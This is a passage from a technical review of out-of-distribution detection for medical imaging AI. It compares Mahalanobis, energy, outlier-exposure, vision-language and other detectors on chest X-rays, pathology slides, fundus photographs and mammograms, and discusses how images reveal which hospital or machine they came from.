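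They then tested real differences. For pacemakers, the AUROC was 0.57 at the last hidden layer, the usual choice, and 0.75 at the best layer. When a model trained on men's films was given women's films, the AUROC was 0.56 at the last hidden layer and 0.72 at the best layer, which was a different layer than for pacemakers. The researchers could identify the best layer only because they had the test results, so a hospital could not count on the higher figures.

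They proposed running four detectors at different depths and flagging an image if any of them flagged it. With thresholds tuned for both pacemakers and sex, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged) of 71%, compared with 68% for the best weighted combination of layers. This modest gain again required knowing the shifts in advance. The top-ranked method in *OpenMIBOOD* also combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers and uses OOD examples to set its weights.

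### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure goes further and uses OOD examples to train the classifier itself. The quantity that training minimises becomes

L = L_ID + λ L_OOD

where L_ID penalises wrong labels on ID images, L_OOD penalises confident answers on the outliers, and λ sets the balance between them. With softmax, the desired answer for an outlier is normally an even split between the labels. Wollek and colleagues instead trained their chest classifier to give fifteen values near zero.

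In this setup, the penalty for each label on an outlier is −log(1 − p), where p is the sigmoid output. If the classifier gives a hand radiograph a 0.9 for pneumonia, the penalty is 2.30; at 0.1, it is 0.11. In terms of the raw score z, the penalty is log(1 + e^z), which is also the label-wise energy term above. Training on outliers therefore directly reduces the quantity that the energy detector uses.

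The method assumes that a model trained to reject the chosen outliers will also reject OOD images that arrive later, and it should work best on shifts that the outliers represent. In Kahya and colleagues' comparison, the ID task was to distinguish two common lung cancers, and the outliers were 516 slides of kidney cancer. Compared with MSP on the ordinary classifier, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of breast cancer slides, but only from 0.78 to 0.79 on a set of colon cancer slides.

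### Agreement between image and text

Some recent detectors use vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions. One network turns an image into a vector v, another turns a text into a vector t, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each label, such as "an X-ray image showing pneumonia". The agreement between the image and prompt j is the cosine similarity a_j = (v · t_j) / (‖v‖ ‖t_j‖), which lies between −1 and 1. The image gets the label whose prompt has the highest agreement.

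Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into an OOD score called maximum concept matching (MCM):

s(x) = −max_j e^(a_j/τ) / Σ_k e^(a_k/τ)

The assumption is that an ID image clearly matches one description and an OOD image matches none in particular, so the score should rise for unseen classes. Cosine similarities are close together, so the temperature τ is used to spread out the softmax probabilities. If an image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 to two descriptions, ordinary softmax gives the first 52%, while a temperature of 0.05 raises this to 88%. MCM has the same weakness as MSP, because only the gaps between the similarities affect the score. An image with similarities of 0.05 and −0.05 fits neither description, yet the first still gets 88% at the same temperature.

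*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined seven medical vision-language models and looked more closely at the one that classified best in each of three medical fields. For chest X-rays, the in-distribution (ID) classes were normal and pneumonia. The detector was supposed to flag three other groups of images: COVID-19 pneumonia as an unseen disease, CT slices labelled normal or pneumonia as covariate-shifted images, and 300 ImageNet photographs as far-OOD images.

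They also replaced the usual prompts with prompts at five levels of detail, describing features such as the type of scan, the anatomy and the appearance of the lesion. The table shows the AUROC of MCM with each kind of prompt, without further training.

| ID images | OOD images | Usual prompts | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Unseen eye diseases | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| | Ultra-wide-field retinal images | 0.42 | 0.88 |
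| | Everyday photographs | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Chest X-rays | COVID-19 pneumonia | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| | CT slices | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| | Everyday photographs | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Lung tissue slides | Unseen type of cancer | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| | Colon tissue | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| | Everyday photographs | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The detailed prompts improved detection of unseen diseases in all three fields, but it remained far from reliable. The chest model got worse at detecting photographs, and its AUROC fell to 0.13 with a single level of the new prompts. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models confidently put nearly all photographs into one class. Meta CLIP, a general model that could not classify the medical images, detected photographs with an AUROC of 0.99. Photographs are therefore not always easy to detect, and medical training may make a model worse at detecting them.

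Training on 50 ID images per class helped most of the methods, but no method was best throughout. In the peer reviews, which MICCAI published along with the study, one reviewer objected that the improvements were not consistent across models and shifts. Ju and colleagues replied that this was mainly due to how the models had been trained and that their approach helped with the clinically harder cases. Another assessor recommended comparisons with other kinds of established OOD detectors. Without them, the study does not show whether scoring images by their agreement with text works better than, for example, using the Mahalanobis distance.

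In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied the level of detail in the images instead of the prompts, combining visual information at several scales. They also generated artificial OOD examples that were hard to recognise. They focused on unknown diseases that resemble known ones, and report better results than existing methods on three public medical datasets.

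### Pretrained features without further training

Kahya and colleagues used text as well, but their detector, ZIO, also needs one example image per class. A pathology model that others have already trained converts a whole microscope slide into a vector. For each known cancer, ZIO averages the vectors of several written descriptions, takes the vector of one example slide, and combines the two with equal weight into a prototype w_c. A new slide with vector f gets the score

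s(x) = −max_c cos(f, w_c)

This method uses the maximum logit score, with cosine similarities as the logits. Unlike MCM, it keeps the overall level of similarity, so a slide that resembles neither prototype gets a score that marks it as unusual even if it is slightly closer to one of them. It assumes that the pretrained model already places unfamiliar diseases away from familiar ones.

The test covered more than 14,700 slides from five public collections. In the main experiments, the ID slides showed two common lung cancers, and the OOD slides showed either cancers of other organs or tissue with a different stain. On one set of pancreatic cancers, ZIO had an AUROC of 0.97 and an FPR95 of 19%, compared with 0.91 and 51% for the Mahalanobis distance. In a separate test on rare lung cancers, ZIO had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the Mahalanobis distance.

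Scoring images with text alone can do worse than chance. When the researchers reversed the stain test, so that the less common stain was in-distribution, the written descriptions gave an AUROC of 0.15 on one collection, while the combined prototypes gave 0.996.

ZIO also had a higher average AUROC than all 40 other methods, but the setup may have put the others at a disadvantage. Many of them need access to a classifier's internal layers, so the researchers trained a ResNet-18, a network designed for images, on the finished slide vectors, treating each vector as a greyscale image one pixel high and hundreds of pixels wide. All the methods started from the same pretrained features, but ZIO used them directly, while the others relied on this classifier.

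### Scores from around the tumour

The scores so far describe the whole image. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's detector, RF-Deep, uses only the region around what a model has outlined as a lung tumour on a three-dimensional CT scan. When the scan is unsuitable, the model often outlines something that is not a lung tumour. RF-Deep takes four blocks around the predicted tumour, collects features from five depths of the network and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that averages the outputs of many decision trees. The score is the forest's average estimated probability that the blocks come from an OOD scan.

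The forest learns from labelled ID and OOD scans, as few as 20 of each. This is a form of outlier exposure that leaves the original network unchanged. The method relies on false tumours having different network features from real ones, so it should detect other diseases in the same part of the body, which a whole-image score can easily miss.

The evaluation used 2,232 CT scans. The near-OOD scans showed blood clots in the lungs or came from patients who had tested negative for COVID-19, and the far-OOD scans showed kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas. RF-Deep's AUROC was 0.96 for blood clots and 0.93 for the COVID-negative patients, compared with 0.87 and 0.85 for the Mahalanobis distance on features from the same network. RF-Deep scored 1.00 on both far-OOD sets. On two kinds of scan absent from the forest's training data, COVID-19 infections and breast cancer, RF-Deep scored 0.95 and 0.97,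 while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.71 and 0.96.

Most of this performance came from the features and the forest rather than from the focus on the tumour. With randomly placed blocks, the AUROC for blood clots was still 0.94, although FPR95 rose from 15% to 20%. Features from any single depth were enough to detect the far-OOD scans. Detecting the near-OOD scans depended more on the early stages, and combining all depths worked best.

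The focus on the predicted tumour also creates problems. If the model outlines nothing, there is no region to score. This happened in 10% of the blood-clot scans and about a third of those in the other three sets. The researchers suggest flagging such scans automatically, which would add few false alarms because the model nearly always finds something in patients with lung cancer. Small false tumours are a bigger problem. When the forest's developers did not assume a particular kind of OOD scan, RF-Deep missed 69% of the blood-clot scans with the smallest predicted tumours in the one data split the researchers examined.

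## What do tests with photographs, limb X-rays and mammograms show?

Developers can make a chest X-ray classifier reject almost all hand, knee and foot X-rays by measuring distance in feature space or by training the classifier on examples of what to reject. The classifier's own outputs are much less reliable for this. Detection also gets worse as the outside images look more like those the model is meant for. Lateral chest X-rays are harder to detect than limb X-rays, and badly taken mammograms are harder to detect than brain scans sent to breast software.

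### Fifteen votes on whether an image shows a chest

Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed of these tests in *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*, the published version of the running example. They trained CheXNet, a chest classifier that other groups often use as a benchmark, on ChestX-ray14. They then mixed ChestX-ray14's 22,433 test films with 3,860 images from each of three other collections: IRMA (many body parts, without the chest films), MURA (upper limbs) and Bone Age (children's hands). They used ImageNet photographs as training material and reported detection results only for the three radiograph collections.

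Their method, in-distribution voting, combines outlier exposure with a vote. Each label c gets its own acceptance threshold t_c, and the software accepts an image if

p_c > t_c for at least one label c

where p_c is the sigmoid output. It rejects the image only if all fifteen outputs fall short. These thresholds are separate from the ones for reporting a disease. Suppose the pneumonia label has an acceptance threshold of 0.1 and a reporting threshold of 0.5. An output of 0.2 then counts as a vote that the image is a chest film, although the software doesn't report pneumonia.

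The vote depends on the "no finding" output, because about half of the films in ChestX-ray14 show none of the fourteen findings. Without it, the correct output in training would be fourteen zeros for both these films and knee X-rays, and no threshold could separate them. They also need different handling, because a healthy chest film can wait in the queue, but a knee X-ray filed as a chest film may mean that a patient's real chest film is missing.

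Adding a "no finding" output isn't enough by itself. The classifier in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* also has one, but its developers trained it only on chest X-rays. This is the model that labelled an image of a foot "No finding", and its highest output for that image was 0.54.

The table gives the AUROCs that Wollek and colleagues report. The last column is the average over the three collections.

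| Detector | IRMA | MURA | Bone Age | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Self-supervised training | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.439 | 0.476 |
| Maximum logit | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.726 |
| Label-wise energy | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.724 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Voting, 3,088 photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.913 |
| Voting, 3,088 IRMA images | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
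| Voting, 1,544 of each | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

The 0.5 in the top row seems to come from the set-up rather than the classifier. Without a detector, the software accepts every image, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. The classifier's outputs do carry some information, since ranking images by the largest raw score gives 0.726. Wollek and colleagues also take the 0.5 to mean that the classifier found lung disease in every outside image, but that doesn't follow, because software can accept an image of a foot and still classify it as healthy.

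Self-supervised training, which makes the classifier also predict how an image has been rotated and shifted, did worse than chance on two of the three collections. CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, averaged 0.376. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate limbs as more normal than chests. The inventors of both techniques developed them on everyday photographs and reported better results there.

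The large gap is between the scores based on outputs and the Mahalanobis distance. At 0.726, an output-based score rates a random chest film as more unusual than a random outside image in about 27% of pairs. At 0.982, the Mahalanobis distance does so in under 2%, although that detector had no outside images to learn from. Wollek and colleagues explain the gap by "label overfitting". On this account, the network was trained only to distinguish chest findings from one another, so its outputs are meaningful only if the image shows a chest, while the features one step earlier still hold information that the outputs discard. The figures are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

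It is also unclear how much the vote contributes. If all fifteen acceptance thresholds were equal, the rule would accept exactly the images whose highest output passes the threshold and rank images just as maximum logit does. Most of the improvement from 0.726 to 0.999 therefore probably comes from training on outliers. The comparison applies maximum logit only to a classifier trained without outliers, so it can't separate the effect of the vote from the effect of that training.

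The outliers used in training affect which images the classifier learns to reject. After training on 8,179 X-rays of children's hands from Bone Age, it separated other images from that collection perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.71 on IRMA's mixture of body parts. Training on 3,088 photographs generalised better, with an AUROC of 0.938 on IRMA. Variety among the outliers seems to matter more than whether they are X-rays.

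None of these figures shows whether the detectors respond to the body part or to the collection the images came from. Wollek and colleagues could have helped to distinguish the two by scoring the chest films they removed from IRMA.

### Limb X-rays in two other tests

Limb X-rays are arguably the most realistic of the irrelevant test images. Besides the misfiled images in PadChest, Wollek and colleagues cite VinDr-CXR, a chest X-ray collection. Among its outliers, its creators found images of other body parts that had been included because their files were incorrectly tagged.

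Çallı and colleagues built their distance-based detector, FRODO, on a classifier they had trained on 38,353 films, only 854 of them labelled with emphysema. FRODO's AUROC of 0.99 was measured on easy and hard images together. With the threshold set to catch 99% of the OOD images, FRODO missed only lateral chest films, and it caught 90% of those. If both percentages refer to the same threshold, the missed 1% is about 148 of the 14,821 OOD images and a tenth of the lateral films. The set would then contain roughly 1,500 lateral films, and about nine tenths of it would be easier images. An AUROC over such a mixture is a poor measure of how well FRODO detects lateral films.

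Many of the ordinary chest films that FRODO wrongly rejected had artefacts, foreign objects or poor collimation, meaning that the X-ray beam was badly fitted to the chest. These rejections count as false alarms in the test, though a radiographer might want to know about some of these films.

In the third, smaller test, *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* uses 400 chest films and 400 limb X-rays, the latter from a public collection of fractures. Its detector computes four scores (highest output, average uncertainty over the labels, energy and Mahalanobis distance) and flags an image if any of them crosses its threshold. It flagged all 400 limb X-rays and 14 of the 400 chest films (3.5%).

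Each threshold was meant to flag 5% of chest films, so the four together should flag at least 20 in 400. The count of 14 false alarms is probably slightly low by chance. The chest films also came from the validation images the researchers used to choose the final model. A detector with a true miss rate of one in 134 limb X-rays would still have about a 5% chance of catching 400 in a row.

The three tests agree closely on the Mahalanobis distance and hardly at all on the outputs.

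| Test | Chest films | Outside images | Best output score | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çallı and colleagues | 21,176 | 14,821 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Wollek and colleagues | 22,433 | 3,860 from each of three collections | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture* | 400 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A likely reason is that the classifiers differ in how well they recognise a healthy chest. The Hybrid classifier identifies films without findings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 for that label, so it can give most ordinary films very confident scores, and a less confident score for a foot stands out. Wollek and colleagues' classifier has an AUROC of only 0.78 for the same label. If it often gives ordinary chest films less confident scores too, limb X-rays are hard to distinguish from them by confidence.

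The distance can fail too. Karimi and colleagues quote an AUROC of 0.81 for a Mahalanobis method on IRMA, well below Wollek and colleagues' 0.973 on the same collection. The difference presumably comes from details such as the network and layer used.

### Frontal or lateral?

Karimi and colleagues tested the hardest of FRODO's categories on its own. They took both views from MIMIC-CXR, so the hospital stayed the same and a detector could not succeed by recognising a different archive. In any of the limb tests, a detector could have succeeded that way.

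Their detector uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial film G(z), and the discriminator learns to distinguish artificial films from real ones. Here, the generator learned only from frontal films. The method checks a new film x as follows.

1. Start from some z and adjust it step by step to reduce the distance between G(z) and x.
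2. Once the distance falls to a chosen level, compare G(z) with x using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
3. Flag the film as OOD if the test's p-value is below 0.05.

The idea resembles reconstruction error. A generator that has only learned frontal films should be unable to produce a convincing lateral one.

At the best setting, the detector classified 97.5% of the films correctly. Every film it flagged was lateral, and it flagged 95% of the lateral films. When lateral films were in-distribution instead, the best accuracy was 92.5%. On the original task, a detector based on edges in the image reached 83% accuracy, and one based on the histogram of grey levels reached 73.5%. These simple features partly separate the views, but not accurately enough for routine use.

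These results are hard to rely on because Karimi and colleagues give the size of MIMIC-CXR (more than 370,000 images) but not the number of films they tested. The percentages would fit a test with 20 films of each view and a single miss, or one with 2,000 of each and 100 misses, which would be much more evidence.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the distance level set in step 2, falling from 97.5% to 82.5% when the level rose from 0.15 to 0.20. The abstract's claim that accuracy stayed above 92.5% under varying thresholds is wrong for two of the five settings in the paper's results. The 97.5% came from the best of those five, and a hospital would have to choose its setting without knowing the correct answers. The conclusion also claims "100% detection performance", but that figure is the share of flags that were correct, and one lateral film in twenty went unflagged.

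### Does rejecting irrelevant images need deep learning?

Some irrelevant images may be easy enough to recognise without a large network. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines this for fundus photographs, which show the retina at the back of the eye. Its researchers work for VUNO, a company with its own software for reading such images. The study uses chest X-rays only as images to be rejected, along with brain scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and other kinds of retinal image.

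The simple method calculates 39 hand-designed features, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them to 100 decision trees. The deep method is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the same task. Both were trained on labelled examples of fundus and other images, so this was ordinary two-class classification with the unwanted types largely known in advance.

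The internal data contained 9,108 fundus images and 36,801 other images, and the external data contained 597 fundus images and 14,637 others. Both methods had an AUROC of 1.000 throughout. On the external images, accuracy ranged from 98.5% to 99.9% for the simple method and from 99.5% to 100% for the network, depending on the resolution.

The accuracy figures overstate how well both methods work, because 96% of the external images were not fundus photographs. A program that rejected every image would have been 96% accurate. With 98.5% accuracy, the simple method made about 229 errors. If all of these errors were on fundus photographs, it rejected more than a third of the images it should have accepted. The AUROC of 1.000 suggests that a better threshold would have avoided most of these errors, but the researchers fixed the threshold at 0.5. Two of the four external datasets, one of skin photographs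 and one of endoscopy images, also appear in the list of internal datasets, so the external data were not entirely new.

The study's main argument for the simple method is speed. At the lowest resolution, it took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 183 for the network. But 173 of those 183 were for loading the model and the image. Excluding loading, the network took about 10 milliseconds and the simple method about 16. A hospital server that keeps the model in memory would probably gain little from the simple method.

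The decision trees relied most on the shape of the bright area, the dark corners and the smoothness of the texture. These features describe the format of a fundus photograph and have little to do with the retina. Such checks are easy to inspect and seem well suited to catching a chest X-ray sent to eye software. The researchers say the features would need adapting for other kinds of medical image. Chest X-rays have no round frame, and the 83% from edge detection on lateral films suggests that simple features work less well on chest X-rays.

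### Mammograms

None of the chest studies discussed here reports a separate figure for mammograms, so it is unclear whether a chest detector would treat a mammogram like a limb X-ray or fail to flag it because of its X-ray texture. The available results instead cover a filter that protects a mammography model from other images.

Adhikari, Joshi and Baral (2025), in *Analysis of Invasive Breast Cancer in Mammograms*, built such a filter from a ResNet-50 and a gallery of known mammograms. The network turns each new image into a feature vector, and the filter scores the image by its cosine similarity to the closest vector in the gallery, which is a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. Images that score at least 0.85 go on to the cancer detector.

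The filter accepted 33 of 34 mammograms. It rejected all 381 X-ray and magnetic resonance (MRI) images of other body parts, and all 21 images in a set labelled "other diseases". It was correct on 435 of the 436 images, or 99.77%, but 402 of the 436 were images it was supposed to reject. Its accuracy on the mammograms alone was 97%, and with so few of them, one more error would lower that to 94%.

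Adhikari and colleagues compared twelve networks as the basis for the filter. All twelve rejected at least 99.7% of the 381 images of other body parts, such as brains and hands, so results on these easy images would not help someone choose between the networks. The networks differed more on the other images. They rejected between 10 and all 21 of the images of other diseases, and accepted between 76% and 100% of the mammograms.

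The 21 images appear to show benign breast conditions such as mastitis, an inflammation. If so, it isn't obvious that a filter should reject them, since breast-imaging software will routinely be used on such patients. According to the paper, the source database for the mammograms holds 410 images, yet the researchers used 1,720. Unless some came from elsewhere, many must be repeated or altered versions of the same films. The filter would very easily accept a test image that has a near-copy in the gallery.

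Problems within mammography are much harder to detect. In *Technical outlier detection via convolutional variational autoencoder*, Li, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2023) looked for technical faults and foreign objects in 30,000 mammograms from an Australian screening programme. They identified seven kinds of outlier, including implants, pacemakers, incorrect exposure and badly positioned breasts. They mainly used a neural network that compresses and rebuilds images, along with two conventional image-processing checks.

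When each of the three methods flagged its most suspicious 1% of images, together they found 61% of the outliers in the test set. With 5% each, they found 83%, but this could mean setting aside up to 15% of all mammograms. Nearly all of those would be normal, because only about 0.5% of the images were outliers. Discarding good images does little harm when cleaning a research dataset, as Li and colleagues were doing, but a screening clinic could not discard so many.

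### Do photographs belong in the test?

Wollek and colleagues assume that photographs never reach a radiology department. If they are right, a hospital doesn't need a detector that rejects photographs of dogs and lorries. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) reflects the same concern. It tests a chest model on the wrong type of image by using CT and bone X-ray images instead of photographs, and calls this test clinically relevant.

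Whether the objection holds depends on the department. Eye clinics use cameras all the time, and the VUNO researchers mention photographs of the outside of the eye among the images that can enter a fundus workflow by mistake, so some kinds of photograph are a realistic test for eye software. For a chest classifier, the objection seems right about how unlikely photographs are.

Photographs work as a first check that can rule a detector out, because one that can't tell a photograph from a chest X-ray has a serious fault. Ju and colleagues found a medical vision-language model that rated photographs as more normal than chest films. Passing the check is much less informative than failing it. The output-based methods that Wollek and colleagues borrowed had done well on everyday images but scored only about 0.73 on limb X-rays.

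Photographs can be useful in training even if the software never receives one in use, because developers may have no realistic outliers to train on, and some kinds are discovered only after the software is in use. Wollek and colleagues' results support this. With 3,088 photographs and no limb X-rays in training, voting reached an average AUROC of 0.913 on limbs and other body parts, compared with 0.726 for maximum logit.

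Using more photographs improved detection further but made the classifier worse at labelling chest films. With 217,818 photographs, nearly three for every chest film, the AUROCs on the three collections rose to between 0.97 and 1.00. The classifier's mean AUROC for the fifteen labels fell from 0.830 to 0.802. The AUROC for nodules fell from 0.773 to 0.728, and for hernias from 0.913 to 0.821. With 3,088 photographs, the mean was still 0.824.

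There is less reason to use photographs where real examples are available, as they are for chest software. The Mahalanobis distance, which used no outliers, did better on all three collections than the classifier trained on 3,088 photographs. Training on IRMA alone gave 0.996 on MURA, and replacing half of the IRMA images with photographs raised this only to 0.999.

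## What gives away an image from another hospital, machine or population?

A neural network can learn to identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from with almost no errors. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, 2018) gathered 158,323 frontal films from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana, and trained a neural network to identify the source. On films not used in training, it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

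Zech and colleagues' experiment shows that a network can identify the hospital from an image's pixels. This matters because a detector can pass many OOD tests just by recognising the collection an image comes from. They did not test an OOD detector, though. Their network learned from labelled films from all three sources, while a detector usually learns from one source and has to notice that an image doesn't belong to it. Detectors vary greatly in how much they use the information that identifies the hospital.

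### Markers, machines and texture

Zech and colleagues looked for the cues by dividing the network's last layer into a 7 by 7 grid and calculating how strongly each region indicated a hospital. In 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 regions indicated the NIH with at least 95% probability, and every film had at least 21 such regions. The corners of the film contributed most. Radiographers place a small metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differed between hospitals.

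Cropping out the tokens would probably not stop the network from identifying the hospital, since regions far from the corners also revealed it. Zech and colleagues suggest that the network could use subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. However, the number of regions that reveal the hospital may exaggerate how widely the cues are spread, because each region in the network's last layer draws on a much larger area of the film. A region in the middle of the grid could still respond partly to a token in the corner.

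Films from a single hospital can differ in the same way. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell which department of Mount Sinai had taken a portable X-ray, and it sorted 5,805 films from the wards and 449 from the emergency department without an error. When they looked through the images by hand, they found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted greys, so that air looked white, and with distinctive text indicating the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner.

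### Diagnosing pneumonia from the hospital

A classifier can use the hospital as evidence of disease. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the films had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Zech and colleagues ranked the test films from both hospitals purely by the hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the images, and got an AUC of 0.861. (AUC here is the AUROC for telling films with pneumonia from films without it.)

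This figure follows almost directly from the pneumonia rates. In the two full collections, 91% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. When a score has only two values and ties count half, the AUC is the average of these two shares, or about 0.86.

A network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test films. Within each hospital, where the source of a film doesn't help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It scored 0.815 on films from Indiana, which were not part of its training. The combined score was higher than either hospital's score because it included many easy comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it.

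Zech and colleagues then varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and the rates for men and women equal. The third column of the table is calculated from the rates, and the last two show the networks' results.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
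|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more the pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals differed, the better the networks did on new films from those hospitals. Performance on the Indiana films did not improve and seemed to get worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but the gains at the training hospitals are well outside the margin of error. Since the design changed little except the link between hospital and disease, the networks must have learned to use that link.

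The experiment also suggests how a classifier's features could come to encode an image's source. If knowing the hospital helps predict the diagnosis, training favors features that encode the hospital. A detector that measures distances between those features would then probably respond to the hospital too.

### What changes when the hospital changes

A new hospital usually takes images differently, sees different patients and has different rates of disease. The three collections differed in all of these ways, and in how their creators labeled the images.

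| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Women | 43.5% | 44.8% | 57.1%, where sex was recorded |
| Films with pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| Films with consolidation | 4.2% | 59.7% | 0.7% |
| Setting | Not reported | Mostly portable films of inpatients | Outpatients |
| Source of labels | Software reading reports | Software reading reports | People reading reports |

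Some of these differences cause others. Hospitals take portable films of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a hospital that takes many of them will have sicker patients and different-looking images. The labels also exaggerate the difference in disease, because the Mount Sinai software counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues say they could not determine which factors made the hospitals recognisable.

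A simple calculation shows roughly how much each factor could contribute to an OOD detector's AUROC. Suppose the NIH films are ID and the Mount Sinai films are OOD, and that films with and without pneumonia look the same at both hospitals. Even a detector that scored every film with pneumonia above every film without it would have an AUROC of only 0.5 + (0.342 − 0.012)/2, or 0.67. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air), the same calculation gives 0.78.

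Age could contribute a similar amount. The average ages differ by 16 years, and the standard deviation is between 16 and 17 years at both hospitals. If ages are roughly normally distributed, a detector that read each patient's exact age from the film and scored older patients higher would have an AUROC of about 0.76. Sex would add almost nothing, since the share of women is nearly equal. Several of these traits together could separate the hospitals better than any one alone. But the hospital network was almost never wrong, which suggests that the main cue was how the images were taken and processed.

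Researchers have to keep the hospital the same to see the effect of the patients alone. The study of Mahalanobis distances described earlier did this for sex, and its detector reached an AUROC of only 0.72 even at the best layer. A complete change in the patients' sex was therefore much harder to detect than a change of hospital often is, at least for that detector.

A detector may also flag some groups of patients more often than others because of the equipment used on them. A detector trained only on Mount Sinai's ward films might well flag emergency films because of their inverted greys, without having learned anything about the patients themselves. The two groups also differed in health, with pneumonia labels on 41.1% of the portable films from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. Similarly, a detector could flag older patients more often if a hospital X-rays more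 of them on portable machines.

### Detecting settings and machines

For *AdverX-Ray*, Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025) X-rayed a clock instead of patients. They used a single Philips machine and changed only the settings: the radiation dose, the distance between X-ray source and detector, and whether the machine took single exposures or fluoroscopy (a live sequence of X-ray images). Images at a normal dose and a distance of 110 cm were in-distribution. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.995 when only the dose was lower, and at least 0.999 for each of the four other combinations of settings.

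The detector learns from small patches of ID images. One network compresses and rebuilds these patches and also generates new ones, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the real patches from the rebuilt and generated ones. Rebuilt patches tend to lack fine detail, and generated ones tend to have fine detail of the wrong kind. The discriminator therefore has to learn the fine texture of real images from that machine. In use, it scores 64 random patches from an image and averages the scores.

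Caetano and colleagues also tested real chest X-rays from a Spanish collection of COVID-19 patients, which they sorted into 29 groups by machine model. They trained a separate detector for each of the five most common models and used X-rays from all the other models as OOD. AUROC averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.92 for a GE machine to 0.997 for a GMM machine. FPR95 averaged about 20%, though they do not say which class they treated as positive.

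Caetano and colleagues cut off the outer 20% of the image on every side before taking patches, to avoid black margins, so these detectors could not have relied much on markers in the corners. Their results are better evidence that the middle of a film can reveal where it came from than the grid of 49 regions is.

It is less certain that the machine alone made the difference, because machines of different models may be in different hospitals or serve different patients. The collection also has more than two X-rays per patient on average, and Caetano and colleagues don't say whether they kept each patient's X-rays together when they split the ID images into 70% for training and 30% for testing. If they did not, some ID test X-rays would have resembled training X-rays because they showed the same chest. The test sets were also small, with only about 83 ID X-rays for the GMM machine.

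Two older methods did much worse on the chest films than on the clock. Average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.56 for a variational autoencoder, which uses a form of reconstruction error, and from 0.98 to 0.53 for GLOW, which estimates how probable an image is. The results differed greatly between machines. With the GE machine as ID, both methods separated its films from the others fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.99 for the autoencoder and 0.88 for GLOW. With the Philips machine as ID, the AUROCs were 0.39 and 0.19, which means that films from other machines usually scored as more normal than the Philips films. A change of machine can therefore make films score as either more or less normal. Caetano and colleagues attribute GLOW's failure to the fact that such models are known to often assign high probability to unfamiliar images.

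### Detecting shifts from grey levels alone

In *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, Frolova, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2022) detected shifts in CT and MRI scans using only the intensity histogram, a count of how many points in the scan have each level of brightness. Their method used no neural network and no information about where things are in the image.

For CT, the method works as follows.

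1. Resample every scan so that its points have the same spacing.
2. Limit the brightness values to the range normally used for viewing lungs, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.
3. Divide this range into 150 bins and record the share of points in each.
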